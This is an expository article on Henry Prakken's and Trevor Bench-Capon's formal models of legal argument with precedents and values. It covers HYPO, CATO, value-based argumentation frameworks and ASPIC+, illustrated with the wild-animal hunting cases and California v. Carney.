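# Henry Prakken and Trevor Bench-Capon on values in legal argument

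## Why precedents alone do not settle new cases

Artificial intelligence and law is a research field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, some of them as working programs. Two of its leading figures, Henry Prakken and Trevor Bench-Capon, studied how lawyers argue for a decision in a new case. Prakken developed logics of argument, in which a conclusion stands as long as it survives the counterarguments. Bench-Capon proposed that an argument persuades by the values it serves. Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner (2013) explain in *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* that these values are social goods, such as legal certainty, economic competition or the sanctity of property, rather than numbers. A decision that serves a value is said to promote it.

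The two lines of work converged on precedents, decided cases that a lawyer uses as reasons for deciding a new one. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, but the similarities that matter in law are seldom found in the plain facts. In one well-known series of cases, judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, uses this example to explain why a program that compares cases needs a layer of description between the raw facts and the outcome.

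### Factors and a fortiori reasoning

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, supplied such a layer for US trade secret law. In *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1988) presented it as a model of adversarial reasoning. HYPO produced a short exchange between two sides. The first side cites a precedent decided in its favour. The other side distinguishes the precedent, by pointing to a difference that makes the new case weaker for the first side, and offers counterexamples. The first side then replies. HYPO compared its 33 cases along thirteen dimensions, which are aspects of a case that can favour one party more or less strongly, such as how strictly the plaintiff guarded the secret.

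In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program to teach law students how to distinguish cases, and replaced the dimensions with factors. A factor is a recurring fact pattern that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders. CATO had 26 factors and 148 cases, and it reduced each precedent to the factors for the plaintiff, the factors for the defendant, and the outcome.

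Prakken and Giovanni Sartor turned this record into logic in 1998. Prakken recounts the idea in his contribution to Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues' *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*. Each precedent yields two conflicting rules and a priority between them:

- if all the plaintiff's factors are present, the plaintiff wins;
- if all the defendant's factors are present, the defendant wins;
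- the rule of the side that actually won has priority over the other.

In an invented example, a company sues a former employee for using its secret recipe. Two factors can favour the company: the employee signed a confidentiality agreement (A), and the company kept the recipe locked away (L). A third factor, that the company had shown the recipe to outsiders (O), can favour the employee. The only precedent has factors A and O, and the plaintiff won it, so A outweighs O.

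Suppose a new case has A, L and O. It has the same factors as the precedent plus an extra one for the plaintiff, so the plaintiff should win again. The plaintiff should also win a new case with A alone, since the defendant has lost the only factor in his favour. This is a fortiori reasoning, in which a court follows a precedent because the new case is at least as strong for the side that won it. In general, if the plaintiff won a precedent with plaintiff factors P and defendant factors D, the precedent settles a new case with factors P′ and D′ whenever P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D. The reasoning assumes that an extra factor for a side never weakens that side. Prakken has questioned whether this is true in general, though it holds for CATO's factors.

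But the precedent does not decide a third case, with L and O. The defendant can distinguish the precedent because the agreement is missing. The plaintiff can point to the locked recipe, but no court has yet weighed a locked recipe against disclosure to outsiders. Logical consistency does not decide the case either, since one can add either "L outweighs O" or "O outweighs L" to what the precedent established without contradiction. In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon found the same deadlock when he drew up the orderings for a set of real cases.

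Precedents normally leave some comparisons between combinations of factors unsettled. CATO's 26 factors divide evenly between the parties, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations for each side and more than 67 million pairs to compare. One precedent settles many pairs by a fortiori reasoning, but Bench-Capon thinks a complete ordering would still take more precedents than are available, and most probably more than courts have ever decided.

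Some methods let the parties draw more arguments from a precedent. CATO grouped related factors, so that a party whose case lacked, say, a non-competition agreement could reply that the defendant knew the information was confidential anyway. Prakken and Sartor allowed a party to broaden the winning rule by dropping a factor from it. If the precedent above had contained A, L and O, the plaintiff in the third case could have claimed that L alone was enough to win. Bench-Capon notes, however, that nothing justifies the broader rule until a judge endorses it. The philosopher John Horty later built the shorter rule into the precedent itself, but did not specify how to tell which of the winner's factors belong in it. None of these methods explains why one set of factors should outweigh another.

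### Berman and Hafner's challenge

At the field's main conference in Amsterdam in 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed an answer, the purposes of the law, which they called "the missing link". They used three old cases about hunted animals, a staple of American property courses, to ask what a judge does when each side has a precedent that the other can distinguish. Comparing the factors revealed the issues but gave no reason to follow one precedent over the other. In their opinions, the judges had justified their decisions by what those decisions would achieve, such as fewer quarrels over ownership or better-supplied markets.

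On this view, a factor favours a side because deciding for that side when the factor is present serves some purpose. A list of factors records which side each factor favours, but not why. Berman and Hafner suggested linking each factor to the purposes behind it, so that a conflict between factors becomes a choice between purposes. Arguing for a decision from the purposes or values it serves is called teleological reasoning. Berman and Hafner also examined GREBE, a program by Karl Branting, and showed that without information about the purposes of its rules, it relied on false similarities between cases.

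A story that Bench-Capon takes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman shows that even a fortiori reasoning depends on purposes. A sign in a Polish railway station barred people with dogs from the stairway. A peasant with a bear on a leash protested that it was plainly not a dog, but the station master turned him away. A bear is bigger and fiercer than a dog, and these differences strengthen the case for keeping it out only because the rule protects the comfort and peace of mind of the other passengers. In a model built on factors, the analyst makes that kind of judgement in advance, when assigning each factor to a side.

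The criticism correctly identifies work that remained to be done, but it is less fair as a complaint against HYPO. Rissland and Ashley had set out to model one necessary part of arguing an appeal, and Bench-Capon thinks it wrong to fault the program for leaving out the rest. Few researchers took up the challenge at first. Bench-Capon returned to it in 1999, drawing on Perelman.

### Audiences that rank values

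Perelman held that a mathematical proof compels every reasonable person, whereas an argument is more or less convincing to a particular audience. When people disagree about what to do, he wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They may accept the same facts and reasoning but give different weight to the ends at stake. Bench-Capon characterises an audience by how it ranks values.

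Bench-Capon applied the idea to a puzzle from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about whether a by-law banning vehicles from a park also bans roller skates. He supposed that a park can serve exercise, relaxation and civic pride. A town that puts exercise first and runs a recreation ground has good reason to let skaters in, while a town that puts civic pride first and keeps a formal garden has good reason to count skates as vehicles. The by-law has the same wording in both towns, but the towns differ in their value preference, which is a ranking of one value, or set of values, above another.

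The formal version followed in 2003, when Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extended a model by Phan Minh Dung. Dung's model contains only arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. A set of arguments is defensible if its members do not attack one another and if the set strikes back at every attacker from outside. Bench-Capon added a set of values, a function *val* that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking. He could then separate an attack from a successful attack, which he called a defeat:

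*A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A).*

An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. So it succeeds when both arguments carry the same value, or when the audience has no preference between their values.

His main illustration is a moral problem from the legal literature. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments:

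- A: Hal was justified, since people may use the property of others to save their lives. Its value is life.
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. This attacks A, and its value is property.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B, and its value is property.
- D: Hal need not compensate her, since he could have taken the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, and nobody should die of poverty. This attacks C, and its value is life.

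If values are ignored, D defeats C, so B has no surviving attacker and defeats A. Hal was therefore not justified, which is odd because D was meant to help him. If values are included, the outcome depends on how the audience ranks them. For people who rank life above property, D defeats C and B survives, but B cannot defeat A, so they accept A, B and D. For people who rank property above life, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B, so they accept A, C and D. Everyone agrees that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, but only those who put property first insist that he pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. He also proved that each audience ends up with exactly one set of accepted arguments, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

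This improves on Dung's model because it separates the points on which persuasion should succeed from those on which people differ in what they care about. But it is rather coarse for legal use, because each argument has only one value, while a court's decision may serve several. The arguments also have no premises or intermediate steps for an opponent to single out.

### Argument schemes and ASPIC+

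To describe the internal structure of arguments, researchers in the field turned to argument schemes, which the philosopher Douglas Walton had popularized in the 1990s. An argument scheme is a reusable pattern of premises and a conclusion that holds unless someone successfully challenges it. In argument from expert opinion, a standard example, an expert in a subject asserts something within that subject, so it is presumably true. Each scheme comes with critical questions that list the usual ways to challenge it, such as whether other experts agree and whether this expert is personally reliable. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, point out that the answers lead to different kinds of counterargument. Disagreement among experts gives a reason for the opposite conclusion, while doubt about the expert's field of expertise undercuts the inference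 from her assertion to its truth.

ASPIC+, a formal framework that Prakken set out in 2010 and later developed with Sanjay Modgil, makes these differences precise. In *Abstracts*, Prakken describes its arguments as trees of inferences that use two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion whenever its premises hold, as in deductive logic. A defeasible rule creates only a presumption in favor of its conclusion, and the framework treats argument schemes as rules of this kind.

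The opening example from Bench-Capon and colleagues, a dispute about a bicycle, shows the three ways to attack an argument. Someone stole Mary's bike, and John then bought it. John argues that he owns it because he bought it.

- Mary replies that she is the owner, because the bike was hers originally. She attacks his conclusion, which is called rebutting.
- Mary adds that John did not buy in good faith, since he paid only €20. This does not deny that he bought the bike, and by itself it does not prove that he lacks title. It attacks the inference from buying to owning. Such an argument, that a scheme does not apply here, is an undercutter.
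- John answers that he paid €25. He attacks a premise of Mary's undercutter, which is called undermining.

Rebutting and undermining can set claims of different strength against each other, so whether these attacks succeed in ASPIC+ depends on a preference between the arguments. Usually, the attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target. An undercutter needs no preference to succeed. Suppose that the law ranks purchase well above original ownership as a ground of title. That ranking resolves the conflict between "John is the owner" and "Mary is the owner" in John's favor. It doesn't affect the objection that John bought in bad faith, because bad faith removes the condition on which purchase counts as a ground of title, rather than providing a rival ground that could be stronger or weaker. If a strong enough preference could rescue John's argument, the exception for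 bad faith would have no effect in exactly the disputes for which it exists. John can defeat Mary's undercutter only with another argument.

ASPIC+ first uses the preferences to sort successful attacks from failed ones, then applies Dung's test to what remains. In a value-based framework, the preferences apply to whole arguments after someone has built them. Modgil and Prakken argued that when arguments have several steps, a preference should apply at the exact point where two arguments conflict, which one can find only by looking inside them. ASPIC+ does not specify where the preferences come from, so they could come from a ranking of values.

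### The papers

The work that brings these ideas together appeared over some fifteen years:

- 2000 and 2002: Prakken alone wrote *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002), after a conference version in 2000. It takes up Berman and Hafner's challenge with the logic that he and Sartor had developed, and it appeared in a special issue in memory of Berman, alongside papers by Bench-Capon and by Sartor.
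- 2010: Bench-Capon and Prakken published a reconstruction of arguments in *California v. Carney*, a US Supreme Court case about searching a vehicle without a warrant.
- 2013: Bench-Capon, Prakken, Adam Wyner and Katie Atkinson published argument schemes for reasoning about legal cases with values.
- 2015: Prakken, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson published a formalisation in ASPIC+ of the kind of reasoning that CATO teaches.

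## Three hunting cases: deriving a ranking of values from past decisions

In each of the three cases that Berman and Hafner chose, the plaintiff was pursuing wild animals, the defendant intervened before the plaintiff had caught them, and the plaintiff sued for his loss.

- *Pierson v. Post*: Post was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds. Pierson killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued, and Pierson won.
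- *Keeble v. Hickeringill*: Keeble owned a pond and made his living by luring ducks to it with decoys, shooting them and selling them. Hickeringill, out of malice, fired guns to scare the ducks away. Keeble won.
- *Young v. Hitchens*: Both men were commercial fishermen. Young had spread a net about half a mile long and had closed all but a few dozen feet of it when Hitchens sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. Hitchens won.

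The court in Pierson feared that letting people sue merely because they had been chasing an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels and actions". One judge dissented because he thought killing foxes was useful enough for the law to encourage it. The court in Keeble wanted to encourage people who supply the nation's markets. Bench-Capon points out that in Young the same fish reach the market whichever man lands them.

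Models of these cases use two or three values, under slightly different names. Legal certainty favours the defendant when the plaintiff has not caught the animal, because capture is a clear test of ownership and a clear test discourages lawsuits. Economic benefit favours whichever party was earning a living. Some models add respect for property, which favours a plaintiff on his own land. Researchers usually treat Young as undecided, use the other two cases as precedents, and see how a model produces the decision for Hitchens.

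### What the factors leave open

Bench-Capon applied Prakken and Sartor's 1998 method to the hunting cases, which gives these rules and priorities:

| Case | The plaintiff wins if | The defendant wins if | Rule with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson | (no factors) | animal not caught, open land | defendant's |
| Keeble | plaintiff earning a living, on his own land | animal not caught | plaintiff's |
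| Young | plaintiff earning a living | animal not caught, open land, defendant earning a living | undecided |

Young cannot win a fortiori from Keeble's case, because he has less on his side than Keeble had and Hitchens has more on his than Hickeringill had. Hitchens cannot win a fortiori from Post's case either, because Young was earning a living and Post was not.

With this method, Young could broaden Keeble's rule by dropping the land condition and claim that earning a living is enough. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, treats distinguishing as a reply that the broadened rule does not apply when the dropped condition is not met. So Hitchens would answer that the broadened rule does not apply to someone fishing in open water. But he could reply the same way whichever condition Young dropped, so the exchange does not establish whether the land mattered.

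### Prakken's method: arguing about which precedent to follow

In *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning*, Prakken proposed a method that lets a party argue for a decision by saying that it advances certain values. The parties can also compare conflicting precedents by their values and use values to debate whether a distinction is relevant.

Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor, in *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, later showed how such a debate runs. They reduce each case to a rationale, a short rule that states the ground of the decision:

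- Pierson: if the plaintiff has not caught the animal, the defendant wins.
- Keeble: if the plaintiff is pursuing his livelihood, the plaintiff wins.
- Young: if the defendant is competing with the plaintiff, who has not caught the animal, the defendant wins.

The Pierson rule applies to all three cases, and the Keeble rule applies to both Keeble and Young. Since Keeble won, the Keeble rule must outrank the Pierson rule, and since Hitchens won in Young, the Young rule must outrank the Keeble rule.

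Their sample dispute concerns an imaginary case in which only the plaintiff was earning a living and he had not yet caught the animal. The plaintiff relies on Keeble and the defendant on Pierson. The plaintiff argues that Keeble takes precedence because following it promotes economic activity. The defendant answers that following Pierson protects legal certainty, so Keeble does not take precedence. The plaintiff replies that economic activity outranks legal certainty because the country's prosperity depends on economic development and not on legal certainty. If the defendant has no answer, the plaintiff wins.

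This works because the logic treats "Keeble takes precedence over Pierson" as the conclusion of an argument, which can be attacked like any other. The parties first argue about which rationale to follow, and then about whose argument for their choice is better. They could also dispute the ranking of values, and Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor set no limit on the number of levels of argument. In this example, the ranking is based on a claim about the economy that no precedent supports.

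The rationale for Keeble does not mention that Keeble owned the land, so it is already a broadened rule. Bench-Capon's discussion of the case shows how values affect whether that omission is fair. He argues that Young's not owning the place where he fished weakens Keeble as support for him, but gives little reason to decide for Hitchens unless owning a pond gives someone a claim to the ducks on it, and he was not sure that it does. Wild animals ignore boundaries, and Hickeringill had not trespassed, since he was on his own land when he scared the ducks.

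### Theories built from factors

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, no longer tied each rule to one case. They describe legal argument as a contest between theories, each of which tries to explain the precedents and to give its author the decision he wants in the new case. The building blocks are factors, and each factor is a triple of a name, the side it favours and the value that a decision for that side promotes:

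- ⟨plaintiff earning a living, plaintiff, economic benefit⟩
- ⟨plaintiff on his own land, plaintiff, property⟩
- ⟨animal not caught, defendant, legal certainty⟩
- ⟨defendant earning a living, defendant, economic benefit⟩

Each triple yields a simple rule, such as "if the plaintiff was earning a living, he wins". A party chooses which factors to include and can merge several rules for the same side into a longer one. Following a rule promotes all the values attached to its factors. When two rules conflict in a precedent, the theory can explain the outcome only by assuming that the winner's rule outranks the loser's, which implies that the values behind the winning rule outrank those behind the losing one.

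In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues (2013) contrast Bench-Capon and Sartor's method with the 1998 method. The 1998 method takes from each precedent the weakest rule that it supports and never goes beyond what the court confirmed. Bench-Capon and Sartor start with the strongest rule that a factor could support and add conditions only to cover more cases.

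In Young, the parties can build a series of competing theories:

- Hitchens cites Pierson and includes one factor, that the plaintiff had not caught the animal. No rule opposes his, so he wins.
- Young adds Keeble and the fact that he was earning a living. Keeble now shows that economic benefit outranks legal certainty, so Young wins.
- Hitchens can respond by including Keeble's land. Then Keeble shows only that economic benefit and property together outrank certainty. This removes Young's argument, but Hitchens still has to assert, without a precedent, that certainty outranks economic benefit.
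- Alternatively, Hitchens can leave out the land, accept Young's ranking and add that he was earning a living too. A decision for him then promotes economic benefit and certainty, while a decision for Young promotes economic benefit alone.

According to Bench-Capon and Sartor, Berman and Hafner's reading suggests that the judges in Young used the last theory. That theory requires economic benefit and certainty together to outrank economic benefit alone, which neither precedent establishes. But if every value is good, adding a value to a set should make the set better, an idea that Prakken and Sartor had each put forward. Bench-Capon and Sartor expect people to accept this idea in most cases. They do not make it a general rule, because values can interfere with one another, and promoting one may then be better than promoting both.

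They suggest choosing between theories by asking how many precedents each explains, whether its preferences contradict one another, and how few factors it needs. They do not combine these tests into an exact measure.

### Four argument schemes

Bench-Capon and colleagues turn this reasoning into argument schemes. For the hunting cases, they omit the land and the social benefits of fox hunting. They keep three factors (the animal not caught, the plaintiff earning a living and the defendant earning a living) and two values (economic benefit and legal certainty). They initially assume that each side is only as strong as its best value.

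The scheme VAS1 reaches a decision in the new case:

- Deciding for party 1 promotes value 1.
- Deciding for party 2 promotes value 2.
- Value 1 ranks above value 2.
- Therefore, the court should decide for party 1.

VAS2 supports the first two premises of VAS1:

- A certain factor is present in the case.
- Deciding for a party when that factor is present promotes a certain value.
- Therefore, deciding this case for that party promotes that value.

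VAS3 supports the third, by deriving a value preference from a precedent:

- Deciding the precedent for party 1 promotes value 1.
- Deciding the precedent for party 2 promotes value 2.
- Party 1 won the precedent.
- The two values are distinct.
- Therefore, value 1 ranks above value 2.

In Young, both sides promote economic benefit. Without the premise that the values are distinct, a precedent like this would lead to the absurd conclusion that economic benefit ranks above itself.

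VAS1 and VAS3 both depend on an assumption about which value a party has put forward. In VAS1, value 2 must be the best that the losing side can offer, since a better one might outrank value 1. Value 1 need not be its side's best, as long as it outranks value 2. In VAS3, value 1 must be the winner's best, since otherwise another value might explain the victory. Value 2 can be any of the loser's values, because the winner's best value must outrank them all.

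VAS4 challenges these assumptions:

- Deciding for a party promotes value 1.
- Deciding for the same party also promotes value 2.
- Value 2 ranks above value 1.
- Therefore, the argument that used value 1 for this party does not apply.

VAS4 is an undercutter used to object that an argument compared the wrong values. In ASPIC+, Bench-Capon and colleagues split it into two rules. One attacks VAS1 by introducing a better value for the side that would lose under VAS1. The other attacks VAS3 by introducing a better value for the side that won the precedent. A party who uses VAS4 may need VAS3, and so another precedent, to show that the new value is better.

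Young opens with VAS1, arguing that he should win because deciding for him promotes economic benefit, deciding for Hitchens promotes legal certainty, and economic benefit ranks higher. He uses VAS2 to support the first two premises, the first because he was earning a living and the second because he had not caught the fish. He supports the ranking with VAS3, citing Keeble. A decision for Keeble promoted economic benefit, a decision for Hickeringill would have promoted legal certainty, and Keeble won.

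Hitchens replies with VAS4. He was also earning a living, so a decision for him promotes economic benefit as well as certainty. He does not have to prove that economic benefit ranks above certainty, because Young has just used a precedent to show it. Young's argument therefore fails. He cannot repair it by setting his own economic benefit against that of Hitchens, because a value does not rank above itself.

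Hitchens still needs an argument of his own, so Bench-Capon and colleagues let him claim that a decision for him promotes certainty, that a decision for Young promotes no value, and that certainty is better than nothing. They justify this by saying that economic benefit appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves certainty to decide the case.

None of the four schemes includes this cancelling step. By VAS2, a decision for Young promotes economic benefit, so Young could use VAS4 himself and object that "no value" is not the best value on his side. Blocking that reply requires comparing all the values each decision promotes and removing those they share. Bench-Capon and colleagues state this rule when they move from single values to sets, and the victory for Hitchens depends on it.

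### Putting Keeble's land back

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Values in legal case-based reasoning*, returned to the hunting cases with a longer list of factors, which includes the land. They compare the whole set of values on each side:

| Case | Deciding for the plaintiff promotes | Deciding for the defendant promotes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson | nothing | certainty | defendant |
| Keeble | economic benefit, property | certainty | plaintiff |
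| Young | economic benefit | economic benefit, certainty | defendant |

On this analysis, Keeble shows only that economic benefit and property together outrank certainty. Either value alone might have been enough, or Keeble might have needed both. Young can no longer cite the case to show that economic benefit alone outranks certainty, so his opening argument lacks a premise.

Adding the land to the 2013 schemes would not have had this effect. Young could still use VAS3 to infer from Keeble that economic benefit outranks certainty, and the inference would stand until Hitchens showed that property was the better value on Keeble's side. No precedent among the three cases ranks property against economic benefit. The burden therefore falls on Hitchens under the schemes for single values, rather than on Young as it does when sets of values are compared.

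Hitchens wins on either analysis, because a decision for him promotes everything that a decision for Young promotes, and certainty as well. He would win even if certainty outranked economic benefit, or if no court had ever decided *Keeble*. The models' correct result in *Young* therefore confirms only that an extra value strengthens a side, not the ranking that they derive from *Keeble*.

The ranking would matter in a case that Bench-Capon and Sartor imagine, with the facts of Keeble except that the plaintiff hunts on common land. All the analyses count the plaintiff's livelihood and his failure to catch the animal. The outcomes depend on what else the analyst includes, if one compares sets of values and adds no preference without support:

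| Further factors included | Young v. Hitchens | Keeble on common land |
|---|---|---|
| none | Young wins | plaintiff wins |
| defendant's livelihood | Hitchens wins | plaintiff wins |
| plaintiff's own land | undecided | undecided |
| both | Hitchens wins | undecided |

Bench-Capon acknowledged that the choice of factors greatly affects the outcome a model predicts. He chose them by reading the opinions, as the formal machinery does not select them. He thought the text of Keeble made it very clear that the economic point decided the case, and Berman and Hafner also thought that the land played no significant role. A decision in the common-land case would provide further evidence. If the plaintiff won, Bench-Capon and Sartor would see no reason to count the land at all, while a win for the defendant would justify the more complicated theory.

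The analysis of Pierson depends just as much on this choice. In the analyses above, only the defendant's side promotes a value, so the case provides no evidence of how values rank. But the dissenting judge saw a conflict of values, and Bench-Capon suggests that the analysis should perhaps have included a factor for the social value of the plaintiff's activity. Pierson would then be a precedent for ranking certainty above that value. He also notes that a factor for capture treats every uncaught animal alike. If possession came in degrees, Young could argue that fish in an almost closed net were already under his control.

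Even when the parties agree on the factors, they can disagree about which values those factors serve. Bench-Capon imagines a pond owner suing a professional hunter who killed ducks on the pond and sent them to market. If owning the land does not promote property, the owner loses, since economic benefit and certainty both favour the hunter. If it does, and property is the highest value, the owner wins. The three precedents fit both views, because in each the status of the land favoured the side that won anyway.

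## California v. Carney: weighing privacy against the need for a quick search

In the hunting cases, a decision either promotes a value or does not, whereas disputes over police searches depend on how much privacy people can expect in a place and how urgently the police need to search it. Bench-Capon and Prakken modelled one such dispute, California v. Carney, in 2010, and again with Wyner and Atkinson in 2013.

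The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Carney* (1985). In 1979 a federal drug agent watched Charles Carney take a youth into a motor home in a parking lot in downtown San Diego. The agent had information that someone was using the vehicle to trade marijuana for sex. When the youth came out, he told agents that Carney had given him marijuana for sexual contact. At the agents' request, the youth knocked on the door, and Carney stepped out. An agent then entered without a warrant or consent and saw marijuana on a table.

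The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a warrant from an independent magistrate. The Court made an exception for cars in *Carroll v. United States* (1925) because a car can leave the area while the police apply for a warrant. In later decisions, the Court added that people expect less privacy in a car than at home, because the police routinely stop and inspect cars.

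California's highest court ruled for Carney because it considered a motor home more like a dwelling than a car. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that both reasons for the exception apply when a vehicle can readily be driven on the road and is parked in a place not regularly used for residential purposes. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, pointing out that the motor home had bunk beds and a refrigerator, that curtains covered its windshield, and that it was parked a few blocks from a courthouse with dozens of magistrates.

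### Thresholds instead of a ranking

Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Using Argument Schemes for Hypothetical Reasoning in Law* (2010), represent the law by a general rule and an exception:

- A search requires a warrant.
- A search in case *c* requires no warrant if there is probable cause, *e(c) ≥ tₑ* and *p(c) ≤ tₚ*.

Probable cause is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The exigency of the search, *e(c)*, is the need to act before the police can get a warrant, and *p(c)* is the expectation of privacy. Exigency and privacy have thresholds *tₑ* and *tₚ*. The model requires only judgements that one situation is more urgent or more private than another, so no numbers have to be assigned.

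Bench-Capon and Prakken use values to explain why the exception has priority over the general rule. The general rule promotes privacy, and the exception promotes law enforcement. When the conditions of the exception hold, the general rule also demotes law enforcement, or sets it back, because applying for a warrant would impede the police, not just delay them. The exception does not demote privacy, since it covers only situations in which people expect little privacy. They conclude that preferring the exception does not require ranking privacy against law enforcement.

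That does not quite follow, because the general rule still promotes privacy and the exception does not. Someone who cared enough about privacy could prefer the general rule even then. Giving the exception priority requires a further principle, such as that a rule that demotes no value outranks one that does. Bench-Capon and Prakken assume a method of comparison with this effect.

Precedents limit where the thresholds can lie. If a court allowed one search without a warrant, it should allow another that was at least as urgent and in a place where people expect no more privacy. This is a fortiori reasoning with degrees. If a court demanded a warrant, at least one of the two conditions failed, and one has to read the opinion to find out which. Stevens relied on *United States v. Chadwick* (1977), in which the Court required a warrant to search a footlocker because people expect more privacy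 in luggage than in a car. He thought it obvious that they expect still more in a mobile home.

The majority's argument runs as follows in the reconstruction:

1. A mobile home has wheels and propels itself, so it is a vehicle.
2. This one stood in a parking lot, a setting that objectively indicates use for transportation.
3. A vehicle in such a setting is in use as a vehicle.
4. A vehicle in use as a vehicle is readily mobile, so the exigency reaches its threshold.
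5. If it is also licensed, it is subject to pervasive regulation, so the expectation of privacy stays within its threshold.
6. There was probable cause, so the search required no warrant.

The dissent attacks step 5 by arguing that a stationary mobile home is in use as a home, and that the expectation of privacy in a home exceeds the threshold. The majority could have replied that the rule about regulation outranks the rule about homes. But Burger claimed to respect legitimate privacy interests, so Bench-Capon and Prakken have him reply instead that a vehicle in use as a vehicle is not in use as a home. They observe that the majority never explained why it rejected the dissent's rule.

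Both sides could accept everything about values in this model. They disagree about whether a motor home in a parking lot counts as a vehicle or a home, and ranking values would not settle that.

The reconstruction also leaves out Stevens's equally firm argument that the search was not urgent. In *Relating Values in a Series of Supreme Court Decisions* (2011), Bench-Capon reviewed the whole line of cases and found "no evidence of a balance between privacy and exigency". As he reads them, the justices who accepted the exception asked first whether the search was urgent, and considered privacy only if it was not. In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), for example, the police had already taken the car to the station, and the Court still allowed the search. On this reading, either urgency or low privacy is enough. The 2010 rule requires both, so the police in *Chambers* would have needed a warrant under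 it.

### Testing a rule with hypothetical cases

Step 3 was the main innovation in *Carney*. Bench-Capon and Prakken trace it to the oral argument, in which the justices tried out each lawyer's proposed test on imaginary cases. Under one proposed test, the police need no warrant to search a self-propelled vehicle with wheels. A justice asked about a vehicle that still had its wheels but had spent three months in a mobile home park, connected to water and electricity.

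Nobody can add this to the facts of *Carney*, because a vehicle cannot be in a parking lot and a mobile home park at once. Bench-Capon and Prakken therefore treat the exchange as an argument about the test itself:

- The conditions of the test, together with relevant background knowledge, support the legal conclusion.
- Therefore, the rule "if these conditions hold, the conclusion follows" is valid.

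An opponent can undercut this argument by adding conditions or knowledge that stop the conclusion from following. In the mobile home park example, the water and electricity indicate that the vehicle is being used as a home, so the expectation of privacy exceeds its threshold and the exception does not apply. The example also shows that the proposed test is flawed because it ignored privacy. An opponent can also undercut the argument by objecting that the police could not easily observe the conditions, as California's lawyer did when a justice asked about the length of the stay, which an officer would not know.

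Carney's lawyer proposed that anything with the attributes of a home should count as one. Justice Thurgood Marshall asked about a van with curtains and a bed. The lawyer conceded that such a van was a vehicle if it was travelling at 55 miles an hour, and proposed instead a test of whether the key was in the ignition. The Court did not adopt that test.

A second scheme covers tests that also state necessary conditions, so the conclusion holds only if the conditions are met. The opponent looks for a case that fails the test but should have the same result. For example, a justice asked about a houseboat, which has no wheels, and California's lawyer answered that the rule covered vessels too.

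Rissland had analysed the same oral argument in 1989. She described each hypothetical as moving Carney's case along one of two dimensions, how mobile the vehicle is and how far it serves as a home. In 2008, Ashley described a process in which one side proposes a test, the other attacks it as too broad or too narrow, and the first side defends or modifies it. Bench-Capon and Prakken keep Rissland's two-dimensional picture, with exigency and privacy as the axes, and define Ashley's two attacks exactly. They also add the steps between a test and its conclusion, so that readers can see which step fails under a hypothetical.

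They do not model how lawyers think up hypotheticals or repair a test, and they leave the full formalisation to later work. Their definition also makes it too easy to attack a test as too broad. Defeasible rules have exceptions, and the opponent may add any conditions and knowledge he likes, so he could defeat almost any test, including the Court's own.

### Comparing sets of values

The schemes VAS1 to VAS4 compare one value with another. Bench-Capon and colleagues think this suits a law with one overriding purpose. But trade secret law, for example, may have to balance innovation against competition, which requires comparing whole sets of values. There are at least three ways to do this:

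- **Strongest member:** ignore the values that both sets contain. A set wins if one of its remaining values ranks above all those left in the other set.
- **Counting:** the larger set wins, and the ranking of values only breaks ties.
- **Lexicographic order:** the set with more values of the highest rank wins. If the numbers are equal, compare the next rank down.

Suppose a decision for the plaintiff promotes two first-rank values, while a decision for the defendant promotes one first-rank value and two second-rank values. Comparing each side's strongest value gives a tie, counting values favours the defendant by three to two, and lexicographic order favours the plaintiff. Comparing the strongest values makes sense if the gaps between values are large, and counting makes sense if they are small. The scheme VAS5 does not specify how to compare the sets. Its premise is that one side's set ranks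 above the other's, and its conclusion is that the court should decide for that side.

Values can also differ in their degree of promotion. In trade secret cases, disclosing a secret to outsiders and disclosing it in a public forum both favour the defendant, but not equally. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore attach a degree to each value, such as weak or strong, which turns VAS5 into VAS5′:

- Deciding for party 1 promotes the set of value–degree pairs S₁.
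- Deciding for party 2 promotes the set of value–degree pairs S₂.
- S₁ ranks above S₂.
- Therefore, the court should decide for party 1.

Preferences between pairs allow a fortiori reasoning. If one pair ranks above another, it still does when the degree in the first pair rises or the degree in the second falls.

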